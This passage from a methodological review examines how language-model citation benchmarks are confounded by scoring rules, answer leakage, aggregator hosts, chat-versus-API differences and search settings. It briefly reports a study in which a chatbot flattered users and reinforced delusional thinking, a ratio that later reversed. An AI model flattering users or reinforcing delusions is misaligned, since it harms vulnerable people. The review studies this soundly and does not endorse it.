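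Replies in the wrong format could also have lowered the scores. The prompt required JSON, and Xu and colleagues do not report how they counted replies that broke the format. If they marked these wrong, a model that guessed at random and sent a quarter of its replies in the wrong format would score about 38%. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Seed and Hunyuan broke the format most often in the generation test but have two of the three highest scores here. Claude never broke it in that test and has the lowest score here.

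Reversed labels, or a script that misread true as false, would also push informed models below 50% and leave uninformed ones near 50%. The four highest scores belong to ERNIE, Hunyuan, Seed and Phi-4, which were among the five worst models at generating references. If every verdict were reversed, Claude would come first with 73% and ERNIE last with 44%. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but it would be easy to rule out.

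Xu and colleagues may already be able to find the cause, since the prompt asked for a short reason with every verdict. Claude's reasons for rejecting 38 valid references should show whether it found a wrong year or could not find the paper. It would also help to add twenty famous papers with every detail correct. If capable models rejected many of those, the fault would probably be in the prompt or the script.

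In this test, thirteen models from 2024 and 2025, reached through one aggregator, disagreed with the labels on most of the 100 references. This does not establish that language models in general are worse than chance at checking references, and the later results of Shi and colleagues and of Khajavi and colleagues make that unlikely. The test also does not provide a useful ranking, because with 100 items each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points, and the top score went to the model that rejected almost every reference.

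### Checking whether the source supports the claim

A reference can pass all of these tests and still not support the sentence that cites it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) test for this in *BibAgent* with MisciteBench, a benchmark they built with 6,350 miscitations from 254 fields, or 25 per field. They argue that earlier tools read only abstracts or covered a single field, partly because paywalls block the full text.

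Paywalls matter more when testing for miscitations than when testing whether a paper exists. Anyone can look up a paper's title and authors for free, but the number that contradicts a claim may be in a table in the full text. A benchmark of miscitations should report separate results for papers the model could read in full and papers it could not. Otherwise, a vendor whose search tool reaches more full texts may seem to have a better reasoning model.

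Liu and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of miscitation. Their test set consists mostly of machine learning papers, and annotators created the wrong citations by distorting correct ones. When the models' answers are reduced to whether a citation is right or wrong, their F1 score is above 89%, so Liu and colleagues do not recommend that version for comparing models. They also caution that the mix of errors may not match the mistakes authors make in practice.

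CiteME, an older test that Press and colleagues published in 2024, reverses the task by having a model identify a paper from an excerpt that cites it. According to Misra and Udandarao, language models alone identified between 4.2% and 18.5% of the papers, a system with search called CiteAgent identified 35.3%, and people identified 69.7%. The models tested are now more than two years old.

Topaz and colleagues' biomedical test has a similar design, but it accepts any real paper with a working identifier, while CiteME requires the particular paper the authors cited. The much higher scores on the biomedical test therefore do not measure progress since CiteME.

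### When the answers are online

Leakage occurs when a model can get an answer from the test's materials instead of working it out, which search makes easy. Of Li and colleagues' 957 natural fabrications, 807 come from submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, which lists its rejected papers publicly on OpenReview. A model that searches for one of the fabricated titles could find the rejected paper and learn why the chairs rejected it. Its verdict would be right, but it would have no such help with a fabrication in a new manuscript.

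Online material can also lead a model to the wrong answer, for example when the model finds a fabricated work mentioned in the paper that cites it. Shi and colleagues instruct their system to ignore such evidence.

If a benchmark is published with its labels, the file can end up in the training data of later models, which may also recall the verdicts that way. But a checker can legitimately use what it remembers of the real record behind an altered reference.

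A less obvious problem arises when a test takes its correct references from the same databases that the checker searches. Li and colleagues took about three quarters of the original records in their altered set from Crossref and DBLP, and CiteTracer queries both. They also confirmed that every unaltered record appeared in at least one public source, so the set contains no real works that are missing from every index. Such works cause many of the false alarms when people check actual papers.

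Researchers can limit leakage by altering a fresh batch of recent records for each round of testing and keeping the labels private until the round is over. They should also save the pages each model opened, so they can discard any verdict that came from the benchmark itself or from a public list of fabrications. To measure false alarms fairly, they need to include some real works that people could find only by hand.

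## The same model through an API, an aggregator and a chat interface

Most of the rates discussed so far come from APIs or aggregators, but people who want references usually use a chat interface, which runs a model of the same name with different software and settings.

### Nine layers between request and answer

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to answer into nine layers. The table lists these layers and shows what a researcher can set, see or only guess. The paper compares vendor APIs with chat interfaces, so the aggregator column is based on the hosting studies discussed later in this section.

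| Layer | Vendor API | Aggregator | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Set | Set the words; guess the template around them | Set the words; guess what the page does to them |
| Account and routing | Guess | Set the host | Guess |
| Conversation and memory | Set | Set | Switch off visible features; guess the rest |
| Hidden instructions | Guess; the bill may give a clue | Guess; the bill may give a clue | Guess, unless the vendor publishes them |
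| Sampling and reasoning | Set where offered | Set, if the host applies the setting | Choose a mode; guess the rest |
| Hardware and precision | Guess | See what the host declares | Guess |
| Model version | Set a dated name where one exists | See the name the host claims | See a product name |
| Tools such as search | Set | Set | Often a switch |
| Filtering and display | See the raw reply | See the raw reply | See the finished page |

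Even the way a prompt is entered can change the request. One chat interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues had their software type the text instead.

The chat app's memory of past conversations could matter more for references. Suppose the psychologist who wants ten papers on sleep and memory has spent a month asking ChatGPT about infants. The app may then favour papers on infants, while her colleague's script sends each request without any chat history. She can switch off the memory features she can see, but she cannot find out whether her subscription, or a test the vendor is running, affects which model answers.

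Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that ChatGPT lists additional sources in a side panel, whereas the API returns only those cited in the answer. Anyone who collects references from the screen has to decide whether to count the sources in the panel.

An API request may carry hidden text too. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked models for today's date without a system prompt. The question was billed as 12 tokens (the units of text vendors charge for) with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Grok's excess was the same on every message, which points to a fixed block of added text. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date, although the request didn't include it and was billed as only 11 tokens. Parikh sent these requests through OpenRouter, an aggregator, so either it or the vendor could have added the text. In a citation test, a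 request for papers "from the last two years" covers different years for a model that has the date and one that has to guess it.

Vendors may also filter replies differently in the API and the chat interface. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025 with 100 statements on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found moderation in 18% of replies from each chat interface, compared with 13% from OpenAI's API and 9% from Google's. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human annotators, so the exact figures are doubtful, but a separately trained classifier also found more moderation in the chat interfaces. A request for papers on sleep would seldom trigger a filter, but one for papers on drug synthesis or extremist violence might.

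### The same questions on two paths

Wang and colleagues also measured the combined effect of the layers. Between March and May 2026 they tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, each through its chat interface and through the closest matching API model. Six of the nine benchmarks they used cover general knowledge and reasoning, shortened from 28,659 questions to 858. The other three are BBQ (social bias), AA-Omniscience (specialist factual knowledge) and AITA (whether a model sides with whoever is asking).

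They asked every question five times on each path. Their software waited until all the sessions for a question were ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so a vendor update was unlikely to occur partway through a comparison. According to the main text, each question had a new chat, but according to an appendix, the BBQ questions shared a conversation. The discrepancy probably matters little, because rerunning BBQ on two systems with a new chat for every question gave nearly the same scores.

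The seven systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through their APIs (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven improved, from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. AITA contributes heavily to the average, with a gap of 11.9 points, compared with a mean of about 2.4 on the other eight benchmarks. Repeated runs agreed slightly more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8%.

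For a comparison of vendors, the ranking of the systems matters more than the average gap. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each path and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, but was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience.

| System | MMLU, API | MMLU, chat | AA-Omniscience, API | AA-Omniscience, chat |
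|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 96.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 95.7% | 91.8% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1% | 93.0% | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 95.0% | 93.4% | 63.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 94.4% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 93.4% | 93.8% | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 14.1% | 11.6% |

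On MMLU, all seven systems score within five points of each other on either path. The shortened test has only 96 questions, so each is worth about one point, and a change of about four questions drops GPT-5.4 Thinking from second place to sixth. On AA-Omniscience, scores range from 12% to 63%, so Gemini 3 Flash Fast falls only from second to third in the chat interface despite losing almost ten points.

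A shift of three or four points would leave most of Xu and colleagues' ranking unchanged, but it could easily reverse the order of GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had almost the same score.

This reasoning holds only if the gap for references is no larger than the gap for these questions, and Wang and colleagues did not test references. They also switched off search in ChatGPT and Claude, which removed the feature most likely to affect a reference list. They could not switch it off in Gemini, so they began each prompt with a request not to search. They conclude that tools "cannot contribute to the observed gap", which is too strong for Gemini because a model may not follow an instruction.

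Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that an app and its matching API model run the same checkpoint (saved version of the model). If the checkpoints differ, part of the gap between app and API results comes from the model rather than the access route. The study used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and individual plans for the others, and Wang and colleagues warn against using its data to compare vendors directly.

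### Copying the settings of a chat interface

A researcher can test whether hidden instructions caused the gap by copying them into an API request. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using system prompts that had circulated publicly, and the copied prompts did not close the gap. The absolute difference between the paths, averaged over the 45 pairs of system and benchmark in their appendix, was 3.8 points without the copied prompt and 4.2 with it. Their main text gives 6.5 and 6.4, presumably from a different calculation.

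The average combines large changes in both directions. On AA-Omniscience, the copied prompt reduced the gap for Gemini 3 Flash Fast from 9.8 points to 2.2 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 3.5 to 8.3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88% through the API and 91% in ChatGPT. With the copied prompt, its API score fell to 63%. Hidden instructions can clearly affect results, but the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and researchers cannot check them.

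Wang and colleagues varied the sampling settings for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. Changing the reasoning setting had a statistically significant effect in one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. Neither benchmark tests the recall of obscure facts, so either setting could have a larger effect on references.

The direction of the difference between a chat interface and an API can also change with the model. In April 2026, *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's API on health questions. With GPT-5.3, 76% of ChatGPT's replies and 54% of the API's asked the user for more information. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. A correction worked out for one version therefore may not hold for the next. Later in the year, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with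 Depression?* (2026), which covers models as recent as GPT-6-Luna, still found lower hostility scores on psychological questionnaires through APIs than through chat interfaces.

### Which sources each path returns

Pu and colleagues, at Duke University, give the clearest evidence on sources. They sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT, with search on. To match ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode as closely as they could, they left the API's system prompt empty, set reasoning to high and asked for the largest search context.

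The answers cited about the same number of web pages, 4.7 on average through the API and 4.4 in ChatGPT, but often different ones. Pu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of pages two answers shared divided by the number of distinct pages across both. It was 17% to 18% for two answers from the same path and 10.9% for two from different paths. If each answer cited five pages, two answers would share roughly one and a half pages on the same path and one page across paths. When websites were compared instead of pages, the overlap was 39% on the same path and 29.8% across paths.

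A user who repeats a question in the same app gets mostly different pages, and changing the path reduces the overlap further. The medical content varied much less. The conditions, tests and treatments that the answers added overlapped by 62% within a path and 59% across paths. A patient might not notice that similar advice rests on different pages, but a scholar who asks for references would, because the answer consists of those sources.

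Encarnación and colleagues found even less overlap with GPT-5.3 Instant. They pooled the pages cited in three runs on each path, and only 4% of the pages appeared in both pools. Without a comparable figure for repeated runs on the same path, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the path.

The difference can be systematic. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the news sources that ChatGPT's web interface and OpenAI's API gave for requests in German. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Two sites owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, supplied about 13% of the web interface's references and 2% of the API's. One of them, welt.de, was the most cited site in the web interface but ranked 61st through the API. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia made up almost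 15% of the API's citations.

OpenAI has not explained the difference, and the study cannot show that the agreement caused it. The web interface also favoured other popular outlets, including public broadcasters, which supplied 34.6% of its sources and 12.2% of the API's. If agreements with academic publishers affected search in the same way, an app and an API could recommend different journals even if neither invented a paper. A benchmark that reports only the invalid rate would not detect this difference.

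### A scholarly test typed by hand

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested scholarly tasks by typing each request into the products themselves, either ChatGPT (with GPT-4o or GPT-5) or Gemini 2.5 Flash. People judged the replies. One task gave the exact titles of computer science papers on arXiv and asked for each paper's full bibliographic record. They had checked that an ordinary search engine returned every paper as its first result. A request failed if any of the records it asked for was missing or wrong.

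| Papers per request | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | ChatGPT, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% failed | 9% failed | 3% failed |
| 5 | 18% failed | 26% failed | 13% failed |
| 10 | 98% failed | 78% failed | 48% failed |

Having more chances for a mistake explains only part of why longer requests fail more often under this rule. If 9% of three-paper requests fail, about 3% of records are wrong or missing. At that rate, 27% of ten-paper requests would fail, but GPT-5 failed 78%.

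The two vendors' products also failed in different ways. On long requests, GPT-5 usually returned fewer records than Wu and colleagues asked for. Gemini always returned all ten, but 35% of its replies contained an arXiv number belonging to another paper. An invalid rate would count Gemini's wrong arXiv numbers but miss most of GPT-5's failures.

In another task, the researchers asked for papers on a narrow topic from a particular month. The three systems found 33% to 38% of the papers that experts had judged relevant, and more than 70% of the papers they returned were wrong.

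Wu and colleagues also report a large gap between the chat interfaces and the APIs. In a test using three papers and a claim about each, the chat interfaces failed 12% to 18% of requests and the APIs 1% to 3%. However, the chat interfaces received only links while the APIs received the full text of the papers, so the gap reflects access to the text more than the choice of interface.

A closer comparison comes from a task that required copying details from a paper, such as the last sentence of the introduction and the caption of a table. All three systems failed at least 72% of these requests in their chat interfaces. Through the API, GPT-5 answered 88% to 92% of them correctly, both with OpenAI's search tool and with a custom one. The API version could make up to ten searches or page visits and took three to five times as long as the chat product. The chat product may therefore have failed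 because it read too little before answering.

Testing by hand limited the size of the study. With 840 test cases and three systems, people had to collect and judge about 2,500 replies. Each figure in the table is based on about 100 requests, too few to establish that GPT-5 (9%) is worse than Gemini (3%). Newer models have since replaced all three.

### What an aggregator adds

The psychologist's colleague might send his script's requests for a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so several companies host it. OpenRouter passes each request to one of these hosts and can switch to another if the first is unavailable. Unless he sets the script to use one host and disables switching, his two hundred lists may come from different hosts.

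Hosts may store the same model's weights at different precisions. A developer typically releases a model with 16 bits per weight, and a host can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to reduce memory use and running costs. Among the hosts that Parikh examined in October 2026, some declared precisions from 4 to 16 bits and others declared none. Their prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to thirty.

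Parikh tested whether the hosts were serving the right models by asking questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a poet". Each model answers these in a consistent pattern, and 40 answers were enough to pick out the right model from 94 in 92.5% of trials. Of 96 endpoints (one host's version of one model) on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they were listed as serving. One endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. Its replies identified the model as Gemma, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's. One of the other three mismatches appears to be the listed model with reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained.

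Outright substitution was therefore rare, but smaller differences were common. Twenty-two endpoints, including the four mismatches, answered differently from other hosts of the same model. One cause was that hosts differed in how often the model reasoned before answering. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% of calls at one, and never at the other three. A citation test that left the reasoning setting at its default would therefore measure differences between hosts as well as between vendors.

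The differences can affect benchmark scores. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and found that scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems, and some of the variation would occur by chance even if the hosts were identical.

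Lower precision does not always explain such differences. *HindsightBench* (2026) ran one Qwen model at three precisions, with the 8-bit version as the reference. The 4-bit version gave stable results, while the 16-bit version differed on one measure. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by probing the limits of their knowledge, found that one host's DeepSeek-V3.2 differed from the reference in a way that its declared 8-bit precision did not explain. *DiFR* (2025) found substantial variation among hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. It also notes that a harmless difference in the template (the fixed markers that a host puts around the user's text) can have the same effect as heavy rounding.

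None of these studies tested references. *KBF* comes closest, because a reference to an obscure paper also lies near the limit of what a model can recall. Rounding might impair recall of such references before it affects common knowledge, but confirming this would require a test with references.

A host may also ignore part of a request. By default, OpenRouter drops any parameter that the chosen host does not support and sends the request anyway, but researchers can restrict requests to hosts that support every parameter. The replies may not show that a parameter was dropped. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test designed to detect model changes could not distinguish nearby temperature settings.

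Many of the models that Xu and colleagues tested through OpenRouter have downloadable weights, so the rates for these models may combine results from several hosts or come from one atypical host. This is unlikely to explain the 80-point gap between DeepSeek and Hunyuan, but it could matter for models a few points apart.

### A fixed name and a changing model

The model behind a name may change even if a researcher uses only one vendor's API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. In October 2025 they ran 14 conversations with the API model gpt-5-chat-latest and compared them with another team's results from August for the same 14 opening messages. The ratio of harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, to helpful behaviour had fallen from about 10:1 in August to about 1:10 in October.

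The two teams' methods may have differed slightly, but chatgpt-4o-latest behaved roughly the same in both months. A difference in method would probably have affected both models, so OpenAI most likely changed GPT-5 between August and October.

Because both names include the word "latest", users can at least expect changes. Some API models have dated names, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, which should refer to one fixed version. A chat interface usually shows only a product name, such as GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI has also used a router in ChatGPT that moves particularly sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot test it programmatically at scale.

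Parikh found no sign of a major change in the models' behaviour over a few weeks to three months. When he repeated a set of questions with 14 models after that time, their most frequent answers matched those from the first runs 89% of the time. For comparison, two halves of a single day's answers matched 84% of the time, though each half contained fewer samples. However, one of his unexplained mismatches involved Mistral's own API, where the answers from the model listed as Mistral Small 3.2 were closest to those of a later Mistral model. The identification changed when he repeated the test, so this is only a hint that the vendor had replaced the model.

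The date of a run is part of a citation benchmark's result. A model that recalled 2025 papers poorly in spring may do better in autumn under the same name, and a reader who sees only the name may wrongly attribute the improvement to a new prompt or a different checker.

### Why few researchers test the chat interface

The main objection to testing the products that people use is that such tests are slow, hard to repeat and may breach the vendors' terms of service. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate a browser, but the sites blocked it, so they entered their prompts by hand. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages back and forth for twenty turns in each chat conversation. A vendor can also redesign the page or replace the model before anyone repeats the work.

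Testing through the app is slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues limited their software to 150 questions every three hours. Xu and colleagues sent each model 1,760 requests, which would take about 35 hours at that pace. A smaller sample may be enough to check whether API results carry over to the app. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy, which would also be slow at that pace but would take only about four hours for one run on one system. Checking the references would probably take longer than collecting them.

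Wang and colleagues saved the complete page for every reply, so another team could score the same replies again after the product has changed, when repeating the test exactly may be impossible. An API test of a model whose name ends in "latest" needs the same records, because the model behind that name can also change.

The legal difficulty is harder to resolve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that terms of service may forbid browser automation even for research. They advise users of their released software to limit the rate of requests and comply with the terms, but a researcher whose university reads those terms strictly may not be able to use it. Typing requests by hand avoids the automation but limits a study to small samples like those in *PaperAsk*.

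Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product, including its hidden settings. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for something similar. Such an API would solve the problems of speed and terms of service, but researchers would still have to trust the vendor that it matched the app. They could check by typing a few dozen of the same requests into the app and comparing its references with the API's.

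## Search and reasoning settings

To make API results match those from an app, a researcher first has to match the search settings, because search largely determines whether a model copies a reference or recalls it. Turning search on often allows the model to search without requiring it to. Whether the model searches, which engine it uses and how it uses the results depend on other settings, only some of which the researcher controls.

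### From request to reference

If the psychologist's colleague turns on search in his script and asks for ten papers on sleep and memory, a reference can go wrong at any of five steps.

1. The model decides whether to search. It may answer from recall if it seems to know enough papers already.
2. It writes one or more queries. "Sleep memory consolidation review" and "sleep and memory 2026" will find different papers.
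3. A search engine ranks the matches and returns the top few, usually as titles, web addresses and excerpts.
4. The model or the vendor's software may open some of the pages. A journal's own page usually has the volume and page numbers, while a news story about the paper probably doesn't.
5. The model writes the reference, either copying the details from the results or filling them in from recall.

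Vendors' APIs expose different parts of this process. The table draws on Rao and Callison-Burch, who used all three APIs directly, and on OpenRouter's documentation of the controls each vendor's native search accepts.

| Vendor | Search record in the reply | Cap on searches | Filter by website |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Queries and source addresses | No | Can allow sites; ignores a list of sites to exclude |
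| Anthropic | Source addresses | Yes | Can allow or exclude sites, but not both at once |
| Google | Queries and source addresses | No | None |

Anthropic's search record may be fuller than the table suggests. Cloudflare, a network company that passes requests to Anthropic's models, says in its *Web Search* documentation that the reply contains a separate block for each search call. Researchers should therefore save the whole reply, not just the addresses.

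The filters matter when the answers to a test are online, as with the rejected ICLR papers on OpenReview. A researcher could stop Claude from opening that site, but the same exclusion list would have no effect on OpenAI's search, and the researcher would get no warning. Google's search has no such filter. The risk of leakage would therefore differ across the three models.

Rao and Callison-Burch could see which pages a search had returned, but none of the APIs shows whether the model copied a detail such as a volume number from one of those pages or recalled it.

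### Which engine runs

An aggregator can use the vendor's native search or substitute another engine. OpenRouter offers search through an older plugin, which is deprecated but still documented, and a newer search tool. Both use Exa, a search service built for software, when they do not use native search.

| | Older plugin | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to search | Runs once per request | The model, which may search several times or not at all |
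| OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok models | Native search | Native search |
| Gemini models | Native search | Exa, unless the researcher chooses "native" |
| Models without native search | Exa | Exa |
| "Native" chosen for a model without it | No search | Exa |

A study of Gemini that kept the default setting would therefore test Google's search if it used the plugin, and Exa if it used the newer tool. A researcher who chose "native" for every model in the plugin for consistency would leave some models without any search.

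This documentation dates from late 2026 and does not show how the plugin handled requests in 2025, when Xu and colleagues probably ran their test. If the current rules applied then, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok used their own vendors' search and the other nine models used Exa.

### Two switches turned on together

Xu and colleagues sent half their requests with search and step-by-step reasoning off, and half with both on. The table gives the share of invalid references, rounded to one decimal place, and the change, calculated from the unrounded shares.

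| Model (2024 and 2025 versions) | Both off | Both on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B ("Seed") | 75.8% | 94.5% | +18.72 |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% | +16.42 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% | +3.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% | +0.83 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% | 21.3% | +0.10 |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | +0.02 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% | −0.42 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% | −0.57 |
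| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.2% | −0.62 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 95.3% | 94.6% | −0.68 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 42.3% | 41.5% | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% | −0.89 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 75.8% | 68.1% | −7.65 |
| Mean | 52.7% | 54.8% | +2.13 |

Nine of the thirteen models changed by less than one point. Xu and colleagues treat every request as one observation when they give margins of error for each model's overall rate. The margin for a difference between two halves of the same sample is twice as large, or three to five points for most of these models. By that standard, only Seed, GPT-5 and ERNIE clearly changed, and Llama's rise could be due to chance.

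The design cannot show which switch caused a change, because

change = effect of search + effect of reasoning + any effect of combining them

GPT-5's rise of 16 points could combine a gain of 20 from search with a loss of 4 from reasoning, or the reverse. Reasoning could also have changed how GPT-5 searched, in which case neither setting alone would have had the same effect. Separating the effects requires two more runs, one with only search on and one with only reasoning on. Xu and colleagues spent about $800 on model requests for the whole test, so the missing runs would have cost roughly another $800.

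Seed's overall invalid rate of 78.64% is much closer to its rate with both switches off than to its rate with both on, so most of its readable references must have come from the runs with both off. The figures imply about 9,400 readable references with the switches off and 1,700 with them on, out of 14,400 requested each time. The number of valid references fell from about 2,300 to about 90. With the switches on, Seed mostly failed to return a usable list, and the few lists it did return may not be typical.

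GPT-5 had no such collapse in output, and its rise remains unexplained. Search may have led it to recent or obscure works that the checker could not find, or reasoning may have led it to cite papers it recalled less accurately instead of famous ones. Hand-checking a few hundred rejected references from each half would show whether the additional ones were fabricated.

### Did a search take place?

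A change near zero could mean that search ran and did not help, or that it hardly ever ran. Xu and colleagues' prompt made the second more likely, because it asked for references "based on your knowledge" of the field. If a model searched on only some requests,

observed change ≈ share of requests with a search × change on those requests

Kimi's invalid rate fell by 0.84 points. If it had searched on 5% of its requests, the rate on those requests would have fallen by about 17 points, a large benefit that would be hard to see in the average. If it had searched on every request, search and reasoning together would have had almost no effect.

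Phi-4's change of 0.02 points is suspicious for the same reason. About 87% of its references were invalid with the switches off, so even occasional copying from search results should have lowered that rate. Most likely, the model either never received the results or did not use them. Telling these cases apart requires a log, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

In other logs, models in search mode often skipped the search. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. Eleven search-enabled systems produced the answers in March and April 2025. For 15.6% of the answers, the log showed no visit to any web page. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini models, 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 2% for Perplexity's Sonar models.

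These rates may not apply to requests for references, since some of the questions were about games or creative writing and may not have needed a search. All of the models are also old. But a difference of 32 points between vendors is large enough to distort any comparison in which researchers assume that "search on" means the same thing for every vendor.

The search logs can also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the GPT-4o models' citations led to pages missing from their search logs, and suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs. An empty log is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that no search took place. OpenRouter's newer tool reports the number of searches for each request, which a benchmark can easily save.

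To measure the effect of search, researchers have to assign it themselves and use the same requests with and without it. Models choose when to search, so comparing the requests on which they searched with those on which they didn't is misleading. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and got 85.1% of their details right. Across all three models, accuracy was 84.2% when they searched. The figure with search was lower because GPT-5 had skipped it mainly for papers it already knew well, not because search made the references worse.

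Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, where they write that the aggregator's switches may not have activated each vendor's full search and reasoning tools, so the comparison measures the effect of those switches rather than what the vendors' systems can do. Yet in their results they take the lack of a consistent effect to suggest that hallucination is "a fundamental limitation of the models' bibliographic knowledge".

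The run with both switches off shows that these models recalled references poorly, though their invalid rates ranged from 15% to 95%. The run with both on adds little support for a fundamental limit. A model that finds the right record through search does not need to recall the reference, but the test could not confirm that any search took place, so it cannot show that search fails to make up for missing knowledge.

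### References when search works

Rao and Callison-Burch provide much better evidence, because they used each vendor's native search and logged it. They gave models the title and first author of a known paper and asked for its reference in BibTeX, a format of labelled fields. The 931 papers consisted of 393 highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, 347 with few or no citations, and 191 from 2025 and 2026.

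| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a search | 94.7% | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Median sources per request | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Details correct, highly cited papers | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Details correct, little-cited papers | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Details correct, recent papers | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |
| Details correct, all papers | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |

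The three models score within two points of one another on highly cited papers, but Gemini leads by more than 26 points on recent ones. The gap a benchmark finds between these vendors would therefore depend heavily on whether it uses famous or new papers. GPT-5 retrieved about six times as many sources as Gemini but got fewer details right, so more searching did not guarantee better references.

The authors conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, because the models did worse on recent papers than on highly cited ones. Memory probably does help with famous papers, but it can't explain why GPT-5 also did worse on AI papers from 2026 (34.6% of details correct) than on those from 2025 (59.7%), since its training data ended before either year. The authors attribute this second drop to search indexes that had not yet caught up. An unchanged model may therefore score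 higher on the same papers next year.

The lenient rule for scoring authors also affects the comparison. The main analysis counts the author field as correct if the first author's surname matches, even though the prompt supplied that surname. By that rule, Gemini and GPT-5 are almost level, at 93.4% and 93.1%. When every author's surname has to match, GPT-5 leads with 82.3%, followed by Gemini at 80.0% and Claude at 76.6%. A third of the references that passed the lenient rule but failed the strict one had incomplete author lists.

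Each request named a real paper, so this test measures how well models fill in a reference, not whether they invent papers when asked for a reading list. It shows that models with working search still make many errors, even when told which paper to look for.

### Links that never worked

Links are easier to test at scale than references. Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links from ten commercial systems, which had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if it had a saved copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

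Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% had no saved copy. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links checked | Dead | No saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
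| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Deep research is a mode in which a system searches many times and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems hallucinate links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Google's system supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, so the average mostly reflects its rate. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search systems. The results are therefore evidence of a problem with Google's system rather than with deep research in general.

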